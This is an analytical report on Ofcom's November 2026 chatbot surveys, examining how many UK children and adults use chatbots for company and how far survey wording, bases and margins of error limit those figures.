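# Ofcom's November 2026 findings on children and adults who use chatbots for companionship

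## What Ofcom published and how its surveys were done

Ofcom, the Office of Communications, regulates phones and broadband, television and radio, the post, and the radio spectrum in the UK. The Online Safety Act 2023 also gives it powers over online services. Ofcom describes its job under the Act as making "online services safer for the people who use them", which in practice means checking that companies have effective systems to protect users from harm.

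On 24 November 2026 Ofcom published two documents about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. One, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), is a news release reporting survey results that show 81% of children and 64% of adults had recently used a chatbot. Some people in both groups had used one for company, which the release's one-sentence summary describes as "children and adults both turning to them for companionship".

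The other document is a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), about the emergence of AI companions and what they could mean for online safety. It belongs to an Ofcom series on new uses of AI and their possible risks. An earlier paper, *The Era of Answer Engines*, covered how AI web search works, which companies lead the market, how people use it and what problems it raises. These papers are analysis and place no new duties on companies. According to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from the Irish online-safety education site Children of the Digital Age, *Artificial Intimacy* considers risks beyond individual harmful messages.

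Ofcom said in a *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, that it was researching chatbots in connection with its duties under the Online Safety Act. The Act covers only some chatbots. *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that a chatbot falls outside the law if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content. An app that offers each user a friendly character to talk to, with no web search and no pornography, could meet all three conditions. Any change to the law is a matter for government and Parliament, and Ofcom says it is supporting the government as it considers possible changes. The number of people who use chatbots for company is relevant to that decision.

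### Assistants, companions and companionship

Companies sell general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, for many tasks, such as drafting letters and fixing code. They design and market AI companions, such as Replika, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companionship use refers to what people do with a chatbot, and it can involve either kind of product. A teenager who tells ChatGPT about a miserable weekend because nobody else is awake is using it for companionship, but someone who opens Replika to practise French is not.

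Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, scanned 110 AI companion platforms, products that aim to engage users "in an emotionally meaningful way" and often let them customise the character. Some sites offer romantic or sexual characters, while others mix romance with coaching, mental health support and general encouragement. The researchers reported that the romantic and sexual sites received 44% of monthly visits to companion platforms in the UK, against 30% worldwide. But they judged that general-purpose tools, rather than these specialised products, currently dominate parasocial relationships with AI, meaning one-sided attachments like those people form with celebrities or fictional characters.

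If they are right, a survey that counts only users of companion products will miss most people who seek companionship from chatbots. For example, the *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), from the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, observed that many of the popular chatbots children turn to for friendship and advice were never meant for that purpose.

A survey's results therefore depend on whether it asks who has used a companion app or who has used any chatbot for company. The second question also counts people who have never heard of companion apps such as Replika. Some research combines the products. *Talking to machines*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that 20% of children who had used "an AI assistant or companion" had had potentially inappropriate or harmful interactions with these tools. That figure covers both homework helpers and virtual girlfriends.

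Ofcom has used the word "chatbot" differently depending on the subject. In *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search*, for which the polling company YouGov conducted 24 interviews, Ofcom defined AI chatbots as a way of searching for information in conversation and gave ChatGPT as the example. The same product can therefore count as a search tool in one study and a companion in another.

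In Ofcom's November survey of children, those who used any chatbot could give "company or someone to talk to" as a reason. Asking about reasons rather than particular products seems better if most companionship use happens on general-purpose assistants, but "someone to talk to" can mean several things. Children of the Digital Age points out that a child who enjoys a made-up conversation with a pirate may feel no attachment to it. A child who asks for advice about a quarrel may also not think of that as companionship.

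Earlier in the year, the digital sociologist Mark Carrigan made a similar complaint in *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, objecting that Ofcom's 2026 report on adults' media use "unhelpfully" equated conversation with companionship. The objection has some merit, because people also converse with chatbots to rehearse job interviews, and few of them would say they were lonely.

### The two surveys

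For the children's figures, Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Among children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Few British children over seven are entirely offline, so this restriction probably changes the figure very little.

The adult figures come from a different survey. It covered 2,081 adults in Great Britain, according to a Bengali report by the Bangladeshi news outlet bdnews24.com (2026) whose title means roughly *Teenagers now rely on AI chatbots to make decisions*. The adult survey therefore leaves out Northern Ireland, which the children's survey includes. Northern Ireland has about 3% of the UK's population, too few people to change the totals much.

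Press reports disagree about which ages the 81% covers. The telecoms news service Telecompaper, in *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, gave it for children aged 11 to 17. Children of the Digital Age and bdnews24.com both gave it for ages 8 to 17, which is almost certainly right. Ofcom's headline refers to "UK children" with no lower limit of 11, and the survey included children from age 8. Telecompaper most likely made a slip in the first line of its summary, since a few lines later it gives the companionship figure for chatbot users aged 8 to 17.

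The coverage does not make clear which company ran either survey, how it recruited people, how it weighted their answers, when it questioned the adults, or whether parents sat beside their children as they answered. These details are easy to find for most of Ofcom's regular surveys. Ofcom's *Statistical release calendar 2026* (2025) lists the official statistics it plans for the year and links many of them to a questionnaire, a technical report and data tables. The calendar, which Ofcom last updated eleven days before the release, has no entry for a chatbot survey.

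The way participants are recruited probably affects the headline figure most. Many polling companies use online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires for small rewards. These people are already online and comfortable with typing into a box, so a panel may well find more chatbot users than interviewers would by knocking on doors. Weighting corrects part of this difference. If a sample has too few young men, for example, the company counts each young man's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population. But companies usually weight by things like age, sex and region, and a panel with the right number of 70-year-olds can still have too many who like gadgets.

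A parent's presence matters more for the companionship figure. A 14-year-old whose mother can see the screen has reason to tick "homework" and leave "someone to talk to" blank, and if that happened often, the published share is too low. A parent's help may still be useful with the youngest children, who can misread a question. In June 2026 Ofcom withdrew the data on S4C and BBC ALBA, the Welsh and Gaelic television channels, from another survey, of children aged 3 to 16 and their parents. The results had departed from earlier trends, and Ofcom suspected that respondents had misinterpreted the questions. Chatbots may be even harder to ask about than television channels. The technology news site DIGIT, reporting on earlier Ofcom research, wrote that many children did not appear to distinguish between different AI tools. They might count the AI summary above Google results as a chatbot, or forget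 the chatbot inside a messaging app.

Ofcom's media literacy survey of adults starts at age 16, but its survey of adults' experiences online starts at 18. If the November survey started at 16, people aged 16 and 17 could be in both the adult and child groups. The period the adults were asked about is also a little uncertain. Telecompaper compares the adults' 64% directly with the children's figure for the last six months, which suggests that both groups were asked about the same period, but bdnews24.com says only that the adults had used a chatbot recently.

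### Reading the percentages

In the children's survey, 9% of those who use chatbots said they had used one for company or someone to talk to. Since 81% of online children had used a chatbot, that is a little over 7% of online children, or roughly 145 children in the sample.

Children could tick several answers to the question about reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Among child users, 54% said they asked chatbots questions or looked into their interests, and 53% said they used them for schoolwork. A child among the 9% may well be among the 53% too. The answers also don't show how often children used chatbots for each reason, so a child who talked to one every night counts the same as a child who tried it once.

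Then there is chance. Ofcom questioned about two thousand children out of several million, and a different two thousand would have given slightly different answers. The margin of error is the range around a figure that reflects this luck of the draw. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of people in the base. The 1.96 sets the width so that about 95 samples in 100 would produce a range containing the true figure. For the companionship share, p is 0.09 and n is about 1,620, which is 81% of 2,004. The margin comes out at 1.4 percentage points, so a result of 9% is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 7.6% to 10.4%.

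The margin of error is wider for smaller groups. It doubles when the group is a quarter of the size, so the same 9% among 400 children, perhaps the users in a narrow age band, would have a margin of 2.8 points either way. These calculations tend to understate the uncertainty. Weighting normally widens the margin somewhat, and the formula assumes a random sample, which an online panel is not. The formula also makes no allowance for children who misunderstood the question or chose not to answer truthfully.

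### What people's own answers can show

Both surveys rely on self-report, so their results depend on respondents' memory and candour. Six months is a long time for an 8-year-old to remember. Ofcom acknowledges this reliance on memory in its regular work, describing its Children's Online Safety Tracker, a survey of children's lives online, as a study of "recalled experiences".

Researchers can also observe behaviour more directly, but this doesn't capture the reasons for it. Ofcom's Children's Passive Online Measurement study, listed in *Media habits (children)*, tracks which websites and apps children aged 8 to 14 visit and how long they spend there. It could show that a child spent forty minutes on a chatbot at eleven at night, but not whether the child was finishing an essay or had fallen out with a friend. In its June notice, Ofcom planned for staff to set up fictional accounts for children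 aged 13 to 17 on social media and video sites and watch what the services showed them. This would test the services but reveal little about why real children use them. Reading chatbot conversations would help more, but can still leave gaps. Children of the Digital Age describes an earlier review of young people's chatbot conversations in which the researchers could read what the young people had typed but not the chatbots' replies.

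It is hard to find out why people use chatbots without asking them. A bigger difficulty is that Ofcom asked only once, so its results show a level but no trend. Older surveys can't reliably supply the trend, because they asked about "AI" rather than "a chatbot in the last six months", and the adult surveys covered different territory. In April 2026 Ofcom reported, in *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*, that 54% of UK adults used AI tools, compared with November's figure of 64%. For children, the figure was 56% in the research that DIGIT covered, which asked 8- to 17-year-olds about AI, and 81% in November. Use may well have grown quickly, but nobody can tell how much of either increase is real. When Ofcom changed the method of its News Consumption Survey in 2026, it likewise warned readers not to compare the results with previous years.

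A single round of answers also cannot show which came first. If children who talk to chatbots for company turned out to be lonelier than other children, they might have turned to the chatbot because they were lonely, long evenings with the chatbot might have left less time for friends, or a change of school might have caused both. All three explanations would produce the same results. To separate them, researchers would have to question the same children repeatedly over months or years, or run an experiment that randomly assigns who uses a chatbot and how much.

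## What the survey shows about children

Of the children who had used a chatbot, 9% had turned to one "for company or someone to talk to", in Telecompaper's wording. The 9% excludes the 19% of online children who had not used a chatbot.

Ofcom's one-sentence summary is accurate, but someone who read only that sentence could easily imagine a much larger share. "Companionship" is also a stronger term than the survey answer, "someone to talk to". It suggests a lasting relationship, whereas a child could truthfully choose that answer after a single chat.

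In research published in May, Ofcom (2026) similarly found that 11% had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Ofcom's summary attributes the 11% to 8- to 17-year-olds in general, but it is more likely a share of those who used AI, who made up 56% of the age group at the time. In that case, about 6% of all children had used AI this way in the May research, against roughly 7% of online children in November, and the practice may have become slightly more common even as its share among AI users fell from 11% to 9%. The questions also differed, and Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), the main report from the May research, drew on several data sources. The two results give a similar rough size for the practice, but they can't show whether it is becoming more or less common.

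### The other reasons children gave

Far more children use chatbots to find things out than for company. The most common use was asking questions and exploring interests, at 54%, followed by schoolwork or homework at 53%. About six times as many children said they wanted help with schoolwork as said they wanted company.

These groups overlap. The top two shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of child users must have chosen both, and as many as 53% could have. Of the 9% who use chatbots for company, anywhere from none to all could also use them for schoolwork.

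It would be useful to know whether the 9% who use chatbots for company also use them for schoolwork. Children of the Digital Age describes a hypothetical pupil who opens a chatbot to understand a maths problem, finishes the exercise, and then asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them. If most of the 9% resemble that pupil, companionship use often grows out of homework help, and a school that recommends a chatbot has reason to care what else it can do. If most of them never use chatbots for schoolwork, they were looking for company from the start, perhaps on an app designed for it. Ofcom could find out by counting how many of the roughly 145 children who chose company also chose schoolwork, but the press coverage doesn't include that count.

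The coverage also mentions only three of the reasons, and the questionnaire probably offered more. If there was a separate option for personal advice, some children would have chosen it instead of "someone to talk to". If there wasn't, a child who asks a chatbot "should I text her back?" could reasonably have chosen "asking questions", so some of the 54% may be having quite personal conversations.

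### How often children use chatbots

Among child users, 35% use a chatbot daily and 82% weekly, according to bdnews24.com. The weekly figure must include the daily users, because the two shares add up to more than 100%. So 47% use a chatbot weekly but not daily, and 18% use one less often.

Both figures cover all chatbot use, including homework and questions about football. None of the coverage includes data on how often children seek company from chatbots, so the survey does not support a claim that a third of child users confide in one every day.

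Even if every child who chose company were a daily user, they would account for only 9 of the 35 percentage points. At least 26 points, or about three-quarters of daily users, did not give company as a reason, so heavy use of chatbots is mostly for other purposes. Perhaps none of the children who chose company use a chatbot daily, or some of them tried it in the spring and had stopped by the time Ofcom asked.

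How often children do this matters because some of the worries concern habits. *Artificial Intimacy*, as described by the website Children of the Digital Age, suggests that the problem may lie in how an interaction develops over time rather than in any single reply. The website gives its own example of a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle arguments with friends and comes to rely on it instead of talking to them. This could happen without any of the replies containing anything prohibited. The website adds that researchers still have to establish how often this happens. A survey question about reasons for use over six months can't establish that.

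### Role-play among teenagers

Ofcom also asked about role-play, in which a chatbot takes on a character. Just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had used a chatbot this way. According to bdnews24.com, this included asking the chatbot to behave like a person and make decisions. Its report does not specify whether the share is of all teenagers surveyed or only of those who use chatbots.

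The part about decisions is hard to interpret. It could cover a chatbot that plays the king in a fantasy game and decides whether to go to war, or one that plays a teenager's wise older sister and decides whether she should drop chemistry. The outlet's headline, roughly that teenagers now rely on chatbots to make decisions, assumes something like the second case. The one-third figure doesn't justify that, because it could include teenagers who have never asked a chatbot to decide anything. The description is also a Bengali translation of an English question, and the original may have been clearer.

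The distinction would matter for safety. DIGIT, covering Ofcom's May research, reported that few children questioned the accuracy of what AI produced. That is harmless when a chatbot is playing a king in a role-play, but less so when a child is using it to choose their A-levels.

Role-play with a chatbot can be a form of companionship, but often it probably isn't. One pupil might interview Henry VIII to revise the Tudors, another might practise French with an imaginary waiter, and a third might spend every evening with a character who plays her boyfriend. All three would answer yes to the question about role-play. Children can also use a chatbot for companionship without any role-play, for example by telling ChatGPT about a horrible day.

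At least roughly half of the teenagers who role-play with chatbots did not give company as a reason for using them. Ages 13 to 17 are five of the survey's ten single-year age groups. If the sample was spread evenly across those groups, and every child who chose company was a teenager, about 18% of teenage users would have chosen it. The real ceiling is probably a little lower, because older children are more likely to use chatbots and so make up more than half of the users. Even 18% is only about half the share of teenage users who role-play.

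### Age, sex, household and vulnerability

The coverage gives the 9% as a single figure for everyone from 8 to 17, with no split by age, sex, type of household or vulnerability. Ofcom's list of its latest research had no separate report on the children's survey on 2 December. The reported data therefore do not show which children use chatbots for company.

The same average could come from 12% of girls and 6% of boys, the other way round, or equal shares of both. By the same reasoning as for role-play, the share among teenage users could be anything from zero to about 18%.

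Ofcom's May research shows that AI use in general rises with age, reaching 66% among 16- and 17-year-olds. Use for companionship may not follow the same pattern. Older teenagers have more privacy and more to be unhappy about, which could increase it, but they also have more friends to talk to late at night, which could reduce it. Younger children may be more likely to treat a chatbot as a person. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

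A breakdown would be most valuable for vulnerable children. In the earlier Internet Matters survey, half of the vulnerable children who had used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all child users. Ofcom's sample may be too small to test reliably for a similar difference. If a group made up a tenth of child users and chose company at the average rate, it would account for only about 15 of the 145 children who chose it, so a few different answers would noticeably change the result. A comparison of girls and boys would be much more reliable because each group would include about 800 users.

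### What parents knew or feared

The survey also included parents, but the coverage contains none of their answers about companionship, so it doesn't show how many knew that their child talked to a chatbot for company or how many worried about it.

If Ofcom asked parents and their children the same question, it could compare each parent's answer with the child's. A large gap would suggest that many parents were unaware. It could also mean that some children had exaggerated, but either result would help in judging the 9%.

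Other Ofcom research on parents is a poor substitute. Ofcom's Children and Parents' Media Literacy tracker covers parental concerns, but this year's edition was published in March, months before the chatbot survey took place. In the May research, 40% of parents of 8- to 17-year-olds thought the benefits of social media outweighed the risks, and 38% disagreed. That question was about social media, and a parent who dislikes social media may be happy for their child to use a chatbot for homework.

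Parents may also know that their child uses a chatbot but not know what the child talks to it about. Children of the Digital Age suggests that parents may feel more comfortable with a service that their child's school uses, even though the school has approved it only for one activity, such as practising vocabulary. The child might be able to use the same account at home to role-play or talk about anything. This is a sensible guess by people who work in online-safety education, but they give no figures for it.

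### How children's answers could mislead

Some children hide companionship use from a parent in the room, but many others could leave it out because they don't count asking for advice as company. Internet Matters found that 23% of child users had sought advice from chatbots. In *Teenagers turn to chatbots as they find it easier than talking*, Fox reported that almost four in ten 11- to 18-year-olds surveyed in England had used them for "advice, support or companionship", which the survey treated as one category. Ofcom's narrower wording would miss some of those young people.

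Other children may not notice that they are using a chatbot for companionship. In Ofcom's interviews with adults about media use, some appeared to treat AI as if it were a person, "often unconsciously", and a 10-year-old is unlikely to be more aware of this than an adult. The products make it even harder to notice. eSafety says that the boundary between assistants and companions is blurring, and that both now offer features such as memory and personalisation. A child can use a homework helper that has stored earlier chats about their dog and last week's row, and still answer "schoolwork" when asked in a survey why they use it.

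The figure could also be too high. "Someone to talk to" could describe a bored child trading jokes with a chatbot, or one trying to make it swear. Some children tick boxes carelessly, and some teenagers give silly answers for fun.

Mistakes of this second kind have a disproportionate effect when the true share is small. Suppose 9% of child users really do seek company from chatbots. If one in five of them hid it out of embarrassment, the survey result would fall by 1.8 percentage points. But if just 2% of the other children ticked the box through carelessness, which would be an ordinary error rate, the result would rise by about the same amount, because there are ten times as many of these children.

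Many child users ask chatbots for advice, so 9% is almost certainly too low an estimate of how many ever talk to one about their personal lives. But a single conversation in six months was enough to count, so the figure may well be too high as an estimate of how many regularly depend on a chatbot for company. Nobody has measured either error in this survey.

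## What Ofcom's research shows about adults

In its one-sentence summary, Ofcom says adults also turn to chatbots for companionship, but it doesn't say how many. Coverage of the November release doesn't include an adult figure comparable to the 9% for children, only figures on other chatbot use. According to bdnews24.com, 64% of adults had recently used a chatbot, 12% had talked with AI-generated characters, and 8% had used chatbots for mental health purposes.

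### All adults, or only chatbot users?

The 64% is a share of all 2,081 adults surveyed, so about 1,330 of them had used a chatbot. It is less clear what the 12% and the 8% are shares of, and the number of people they represent depends heavily on this.

| What adults said | If the base is all adults | If the base is chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with AI-generated characters (12%) | About 250 people, or 12% of adults | About 160 people, or 8% of adults |
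| Used chatbots for mental health purposes (8%) | About 165 people, or 8% of adults | About 105 people, or 5% of adults |

The wording in bdnews24.com slightly suggests that the adult figures are shares of all adults. Its article introduces the children's figure for daily use with "among them", meaning the children who use chatbots, but doesn't use the phrase before the adult figures. This is weak evidence, because the phrase is also missing before the schoolwork figure, which Telecompaper gives as a share of child users. Ofcom's usual practice suggests that the adult figures are shares of adult users, since the children's 9% and the figure for adult conversation that Ofcom published in April are both shares of users.

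Great Britain has a little over 50 million adults, so the safer estimates are that roughly four to six million have talked with AI characters and roughly three to four million have used a chatbot for their mental health. Uncertainty about which group the percentages describe matters more here than sampling error. If the 12% is a share of all adults, its margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, while switching the group changes it by more than four points.

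### The figures nearest to companionship

The 12% has the same weakness as the teenagers' figure, because talking with an AI-generated character is a form of role-play. It can include an adult who spent ten minutes asking a Napoleon chatbot about Waterloo, and it may leave out one who confides in plain ChatGPT. That could be a big omission if Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues are right that most attachments to AI form on general-purpose tools.

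The mental health figure is an imperfect measure of companionship for a different reason. It may include people who looked up the side effects of an antidepressant or asked for a breathing exercise before a flight, without wanting company. It may also miss the many lonely people who wouldn't describe an evening's chat as a mental health matter.

Combining the two figures doesn't help much. If both are percentages of the same group, between 12% and 20% of that group did at least one of the two things, depending on how many did both. That range leaves out anyone who looked to a chatbot for company in another way.

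Ofcom may have asked adults the same question about company that it asked children, in which case an adult share exists and the press didn't report it. Or the summary's claim about adults may rest on the 12%. That would be weak support, since talking to a character is much closer to the role-play Ofcom asked teenagers about than to using a chatbot for company.

A survey by the polling company Ipsos (2025) came closer to asking adults directly about companionship. Of the 2,189 people in its base, 11% said they had used AI as "a companion / someone to talk with", and 18% said they had used it for advice about personal problems. These were separate options, and the difference between the results is another reason not to treat the mental health figure as a measure of companionship. The 11% can't replace the figure missing from Ofcom's data, because Ipsos asked different people a different question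 a year earlier.

The coverage also doesn't show how often adults use chatbots, for company or anything else. The daily and weekly figures in bdnews24.com are for children. The coverage doesn't split the adult results by age or sex either, so the 12% could be mostly young men trying out characters for fun, or a fairly even mix of adults.

### Ofcom's April research

Ofcom's earlier research on adults makes it clearer which respondents each figure covers, and it gives some figures by age. *Adults' media use and attitudes* is Ofcom's annual report on people aged 16 and over, based largely on its Adults' Media Literacy Tracker survey. For the edition published in April 2026, Ofcom questioned 7,533 UK adults between 29 September and 28 November 2025, some through online panels and some face to face.

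In that survey, 54% of adults used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, including 79% of those aged 16 to 24 and 74% of those aged 25 to 34. These two groups make up about three in ten UK adults, so about 45% of people aged 35 and over must have used AI too for the average to be 54%.

Among the AI users, 12% said they used it "for conversational purposes". That works out at about 6.5% of all adults, or roughly 490 people in the survey.

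Conversation was more common among AI users aged 25 to 34, at 19%. The release gives no figure for ages 16 to 24, but it describes the share as "rising to" 19%, a phrase that normally introduces the highest group. If 25 to 34 is the highest group, the youngest adults are the most likely to use AI but not the most likely to chat with it. People aged 25 to 34 are about a sixth of UK adults but would account for more than a third of those who use AI for conversation. The average among AI users of all other ages would be about 10%.

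Ofcom (2026) did not compare men and women. In the report's foreword, Ofcom explained that it had concentrated on age and socio-economic group, and planned to publish further analysis by gender, nation and ethnic group later in the year. The sample is large enough to compare men and women. It includes about 4,070 AI users, so if half of them are women, a gap of two percentage points would be statistically significant. In the November survey, the gap would have to be about three points, or more if only chatbot users answered the question.

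The April release also drew on Ofcom's *Adults' Media Lives*, for which researchers have interviewed people on camera about their media habits every year since 2005. They interview about 20 participants at home, for up to 90 minutes each. More than half have taken part for at least 15 years, so even if they joined at 16 they are now over 30. The interviews can show what using AI for company is like, but they can't show how common it is, because there are so few participants and most are past the age when AI use is highest.

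One participant, who works from home, described spending the day alone with the dog and typing for hours between calls. This person thought imagining someone at the other end perhaps "makes it less isolating". After a break-up, another asked ChatGPT whether their feelings were normal, what their ex-boyfriend might be feeling and how to answer his message.

### Is conversation companionship?

Both interviews appear in the blog post where Carrigan objected that Ofcom had equated conversation with companionship. His objection is understandable. The April release has "AI companionship" in its title and "companionship" again in the heading above the AI results, but the only statistic under that heading that relates to companionship is the 12% who use AI for conversation.

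Carrigan suggests that people may pass through what he calls a pipeline, from instrumental use, meaning they want a task done, to conversation, companionship and finally dependence. He expects the conditions for each step to become more common, especially if companies tune their models to hold people's attention at a time when many are lonely or anxious about the future. A survey that treats chatting with an AI and relying on it for company as the same thing can't measure how many people go from one to the other, which matters to anyone who shares this concern.

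Carrigan is right about the wording, because "conversational purposes" could also cover rehearsing a job interview. Ofcom used much more direct wording in its May research on children, when it reported the share who had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The phrase in the adult release may be shorthand for a more specific answer on the questionnaire, in which case the problem is in the summary rather than the survey. But as published, the 12% figure measures conversation in general. The Ipsos answer option has a milder version of the same problem, since it combines "companion" with "someone to talk with".

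The interviews give Ofcom more support. The home worker is clearly talking about company. The break-up example is less clear, because the participant wanted help with a message and wouldn't have put ChatGPT's advice above a friend's. They said they used it "as more of a confirmation". That sounds like reassurance, and according to Carrigan, Ofcom wrote of people using AI for "reassurance or support". So at least one participant gets some company from AI, but the interviews don't show how many of the 12% do.

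The home worker also doesn't fit Carrigan's pipeline well. The typing seems to be ordinary work, and the feeling of company came with it, without a separate stage of chatting for its own sake. If asked in a survey what they used AI for, this person might well answer "work" and never mention conversation. Besides including people who have no interest in company, the 12% would then miss some who get it without looking for it, so it can't serve as an upper limit on companionship.

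Carrigan presents the pipeline as a hypothesis, and it can't be tested with Ofcom's figures. In autumn 2025, 88% of AI users did not report using it for conversation, so most had not gone past the first stage, but many may have only just started using AI. *Adults' Media Lives* follows the same people from year to year, but its 20 participants are far too few to show whether people move along the stages.

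### From April to November

Ofcom's figure for adult AI use rose from three in ten in *Top trends from our latest look at the UK's media lives* (May 2025) to 54% in April 2026 and 64% in November. Adult use has very probably gone up, since these increases are much too large to be explained by sampling error. The margin of error is about one percentage point for the 54% figure and two for the 64% figure.

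The speed of the rise is much less certain, because Ofcom changed its method between the first two figures. It went back to a single survey so that it could compare people's answers across more questions, and it described this year's trends as only "indicative".

The rise from 54% to 64% may also partly reflect a change in survey method. Ofcom conducted some of the interviews for the April figure face to face, whereas the November survey may have been entirely online. If one adult in 20 is offline and none of them use AI, leaving them out would raise 54% to 57%, so three of the ten points would not reflect growth.

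The change of wording probably has the opposite effect. "AI tools" is broader than "chatbots" and could include image generators, for instance, so the April figure may be a little high for a comparison with November, and the real rise could be more than ten points.

The publication dates are seven months apart, but the answers published in April date from autumn 2025. If Ofcom questioned adults for the November findings at about the same time as children, in August and September 2026, the two sets of answers are closer to ten or eleven months apart.

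The two surveys don't show a trend in companionship because their questions differed. In April, 12% of AI users used AI for conversation. In November, 12% of either all adults or chatbot users had talked with AI-generated characters. Comparing these figures could misleadingly suggest no change, or a near doubling if April's figure is converted to 6.5% of all adults and November's is assumed to cover all adults too. The next annual adult survey could provide a proper comparison for conversation if Ofcom keeps both the question and the new method.

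## How the children's figures compare with the adults'

Ofcom's figures for children and adults mostly measure different things, so the table puts each child figure beside the closest adult one. The November figures come from Telecompaper, bdnews24.com and Children of the Digital Age, and the earlier ones from research Ofcom published in April and May.

| Subject | Children (all UK) | Adults |
|---|---|---|
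| Any chatbot use, November | 81% of online children aged 8–17, in the past six months | 64% of all adults surveyed in Great Britain, "recently" |
| Company, November | 9% of chatbot users aged 8–17, "for company or someone to talk to" | 12% in Great Britain talked with AI-generated characters, and 8% used chatbots for mental health purposes (base unclear) |
| Role-play, November | Just over a third of ages 13–17 (base unclear) | The same 12% for AI-generated characters |
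| Conversation, April and May | 11% of ages 8–17, as someone to talk to or "as a friend" (probably of AI users) | 12% of UK AI users aged 16 and over, "for conversational purposes" |

The second row's figures, 12% of adults and 9% of children, may not be comparable, because the 9% is a share of users and the 12% may not be. They are therefore not enough to conclude that adults are keener than children on a chatbot's company.

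### Putting the figures on the same base

Multiplying a share of chatbot users by the proportion of people who use chatbots gives a share of everyone. For children, 9% of users is 0.09 × 0.81, or 7.3% of all online children. Dividing by that proportion converts a share of everyone into a share of users. If 12% of all adults have talked with AI characters, that is 0.12 ÷ 0.64, or 18.8% of adult chatbot users, assuming that everyone in the 12% is also in the 64% who use chatbots.

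The next table does this for both possible readings of the adult figures, with approximate margins of error in percentage points.

| Figure | Share of chatbot users | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Children: company | 9% ± 1.4 | 7.3% ± 1.1 |
| Adults: AI characters, if the 12% is of users | 12% ± 1.7 | 7.7% ± 1.1 |
| Adults: AI characters, if the 12% is of all adults | 18.8% ± 2.1 | 12% ± 1.4 |
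| Adults: mental health, if the 8% is of users | 8% ± 1.5 | 5.1% ± 0.9 |
| Adults: mental health, if the 8% is of all adults | 12.5% ± 1.8 | 8% ± 1.2 |

If the 12% is a share of adults who use chatbots, companionship use is three points higher among adult users than among child users. It is almost the same across all adults and all children, because a smaller share of adults use chatbots. If the 12% is a share of all adults, companionship use is higher among adults on both measures.

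For mental health, whether the adults' figure is higher than the children's depends on what the 8% is a share of. If it is a share of adult users, then 5.1% of all adults use chatbots for mental health, compared with 7.3% of all children who use them for company. If it is a share of all adults, then 12.5% of adult users do so, compared with 9% of child users who seek company.

The comparison in the earlier research also depends on which children the 11% covers. If it is a share of children who use AI, it is about level with the adults' 12%. But Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) gives the 11% for all 8- to 17-year-olds. If that wording is exact, the figure among children who use AI would be nearly 20%, well above the adults' figure.

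The share of chatbot users who seek company from a chatbot shows how inclined users are to do so, and the share of all people shows how common this is in the population. It would be misleading to compare one kind of share for children with the other for adults.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

The children's and adults' figures come from separate samples, each with its own sampling error, so the margin of error on the gap between them is wider than the margin on either figure. It equals the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For chatbot use in general, the margins are 1.7 points for children and 2.1 for adults, which gives 2.7 for the gap. The gap is 17 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

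The three-point gap between 9% of child users and 12% of adult users is only just larger than its margin of error of 2.2 points. The ranges around the two figures overlap slightly, but chance would explain the gap only if both samples were off in opposite directions. Rounding could undo this result. Ofcom published whole percentages, and if the unrounded figures were 9.4% and 11.6%, the gap would be 2.2 points, no larger than its margin. Weighting also widens the margin, and if it did so by more than about a third, even a full three-point gap would be within the range of chance. Weighting more usually widens margins by a tenth or a fifth, but the coverage doesn't give the information needed to calculate its effect here.

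If the 12% covers all adults, the gaps between children and adults are much less likely to be due to sampling error. The gap is 9.8 percentage points among users, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, and 4.7 points in the population, with a margin of 1.8.

For mental health, children lead adults by 2.2 points on one reading of the 8% (margin of error 1.5), while adults lead children by 3.5 points on the other (margin of error 2.3). The two readings give opposite results, and both are statistically significant. A margin of error assumes that the base is known, so it doesn't account for the risk of choosing the wrong one.

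### Using chatbots at all

In the first half of its one-sentence summary, Ofcom says young people are "leading the UK's adoption of AI chatbots". It doesn't say that children lead in using chatbots for companionship, though a hurried reader could easily apply "leading" to the second half too.

The claim about adoption holds up well as a comparison of averages, and the pattern isn't new. The market research news site Research Live (November 2023) reported Ofcom's finding that 79% of online teenagers aged 13 to 17 used generative AI tools, compared with 40% of children aged 7 to 12 and 31% of adults. If each year of age counts equally, about 58% of 7- to 17-year-olds used the tools, 27 percentage points more than adults. Some of the gap came from the 24% of adult non-users, about one in six of all adults, who did not know what the technology was.

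More children than adults used AI in every set of surveys, and the gap in November was far too large to be due to chance. The size of the gap is much less certain. It was 27 points in one set of surveys, two points in the research Ofcom published this spring (56% of children and 54% of adults), and 17 points in November. Changes in wording and method seem a better explanation for these swings than a real collapse and recovery in children's enthusiasm.

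Children's higher use of chatbots does not mean they are more likely to seek company from them. A child who uses a chatbot only for help with fractions counts toward the 81% but not the 9%. If schools persuaded every remaining child to use one for homework, children's lead over adults in chatbot use would grow, and the 9% would probably fall.

### Why the companionship figures don't match

The biggest obstacle to comparing the two groups is that Ofcom's published figures measure a reason for using chatbots among children, but activities among adults. Children chose "company or someone to talk to" as a reason for using a chatbot, while adults reported having talked with an AI-generated character, which they may have done only once or as a joke.

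The teenagers' role-play figure is a closer match for the adults' 12% than the children's figure for company is. On the bases that give the smallest gap, about 34% of teenage users role-play, compared with 18.8% of adult users. Adults therefore look keener than children when the adult figure is compared with the children's figure for company, but much less keen when it is compared with the role-play figure.

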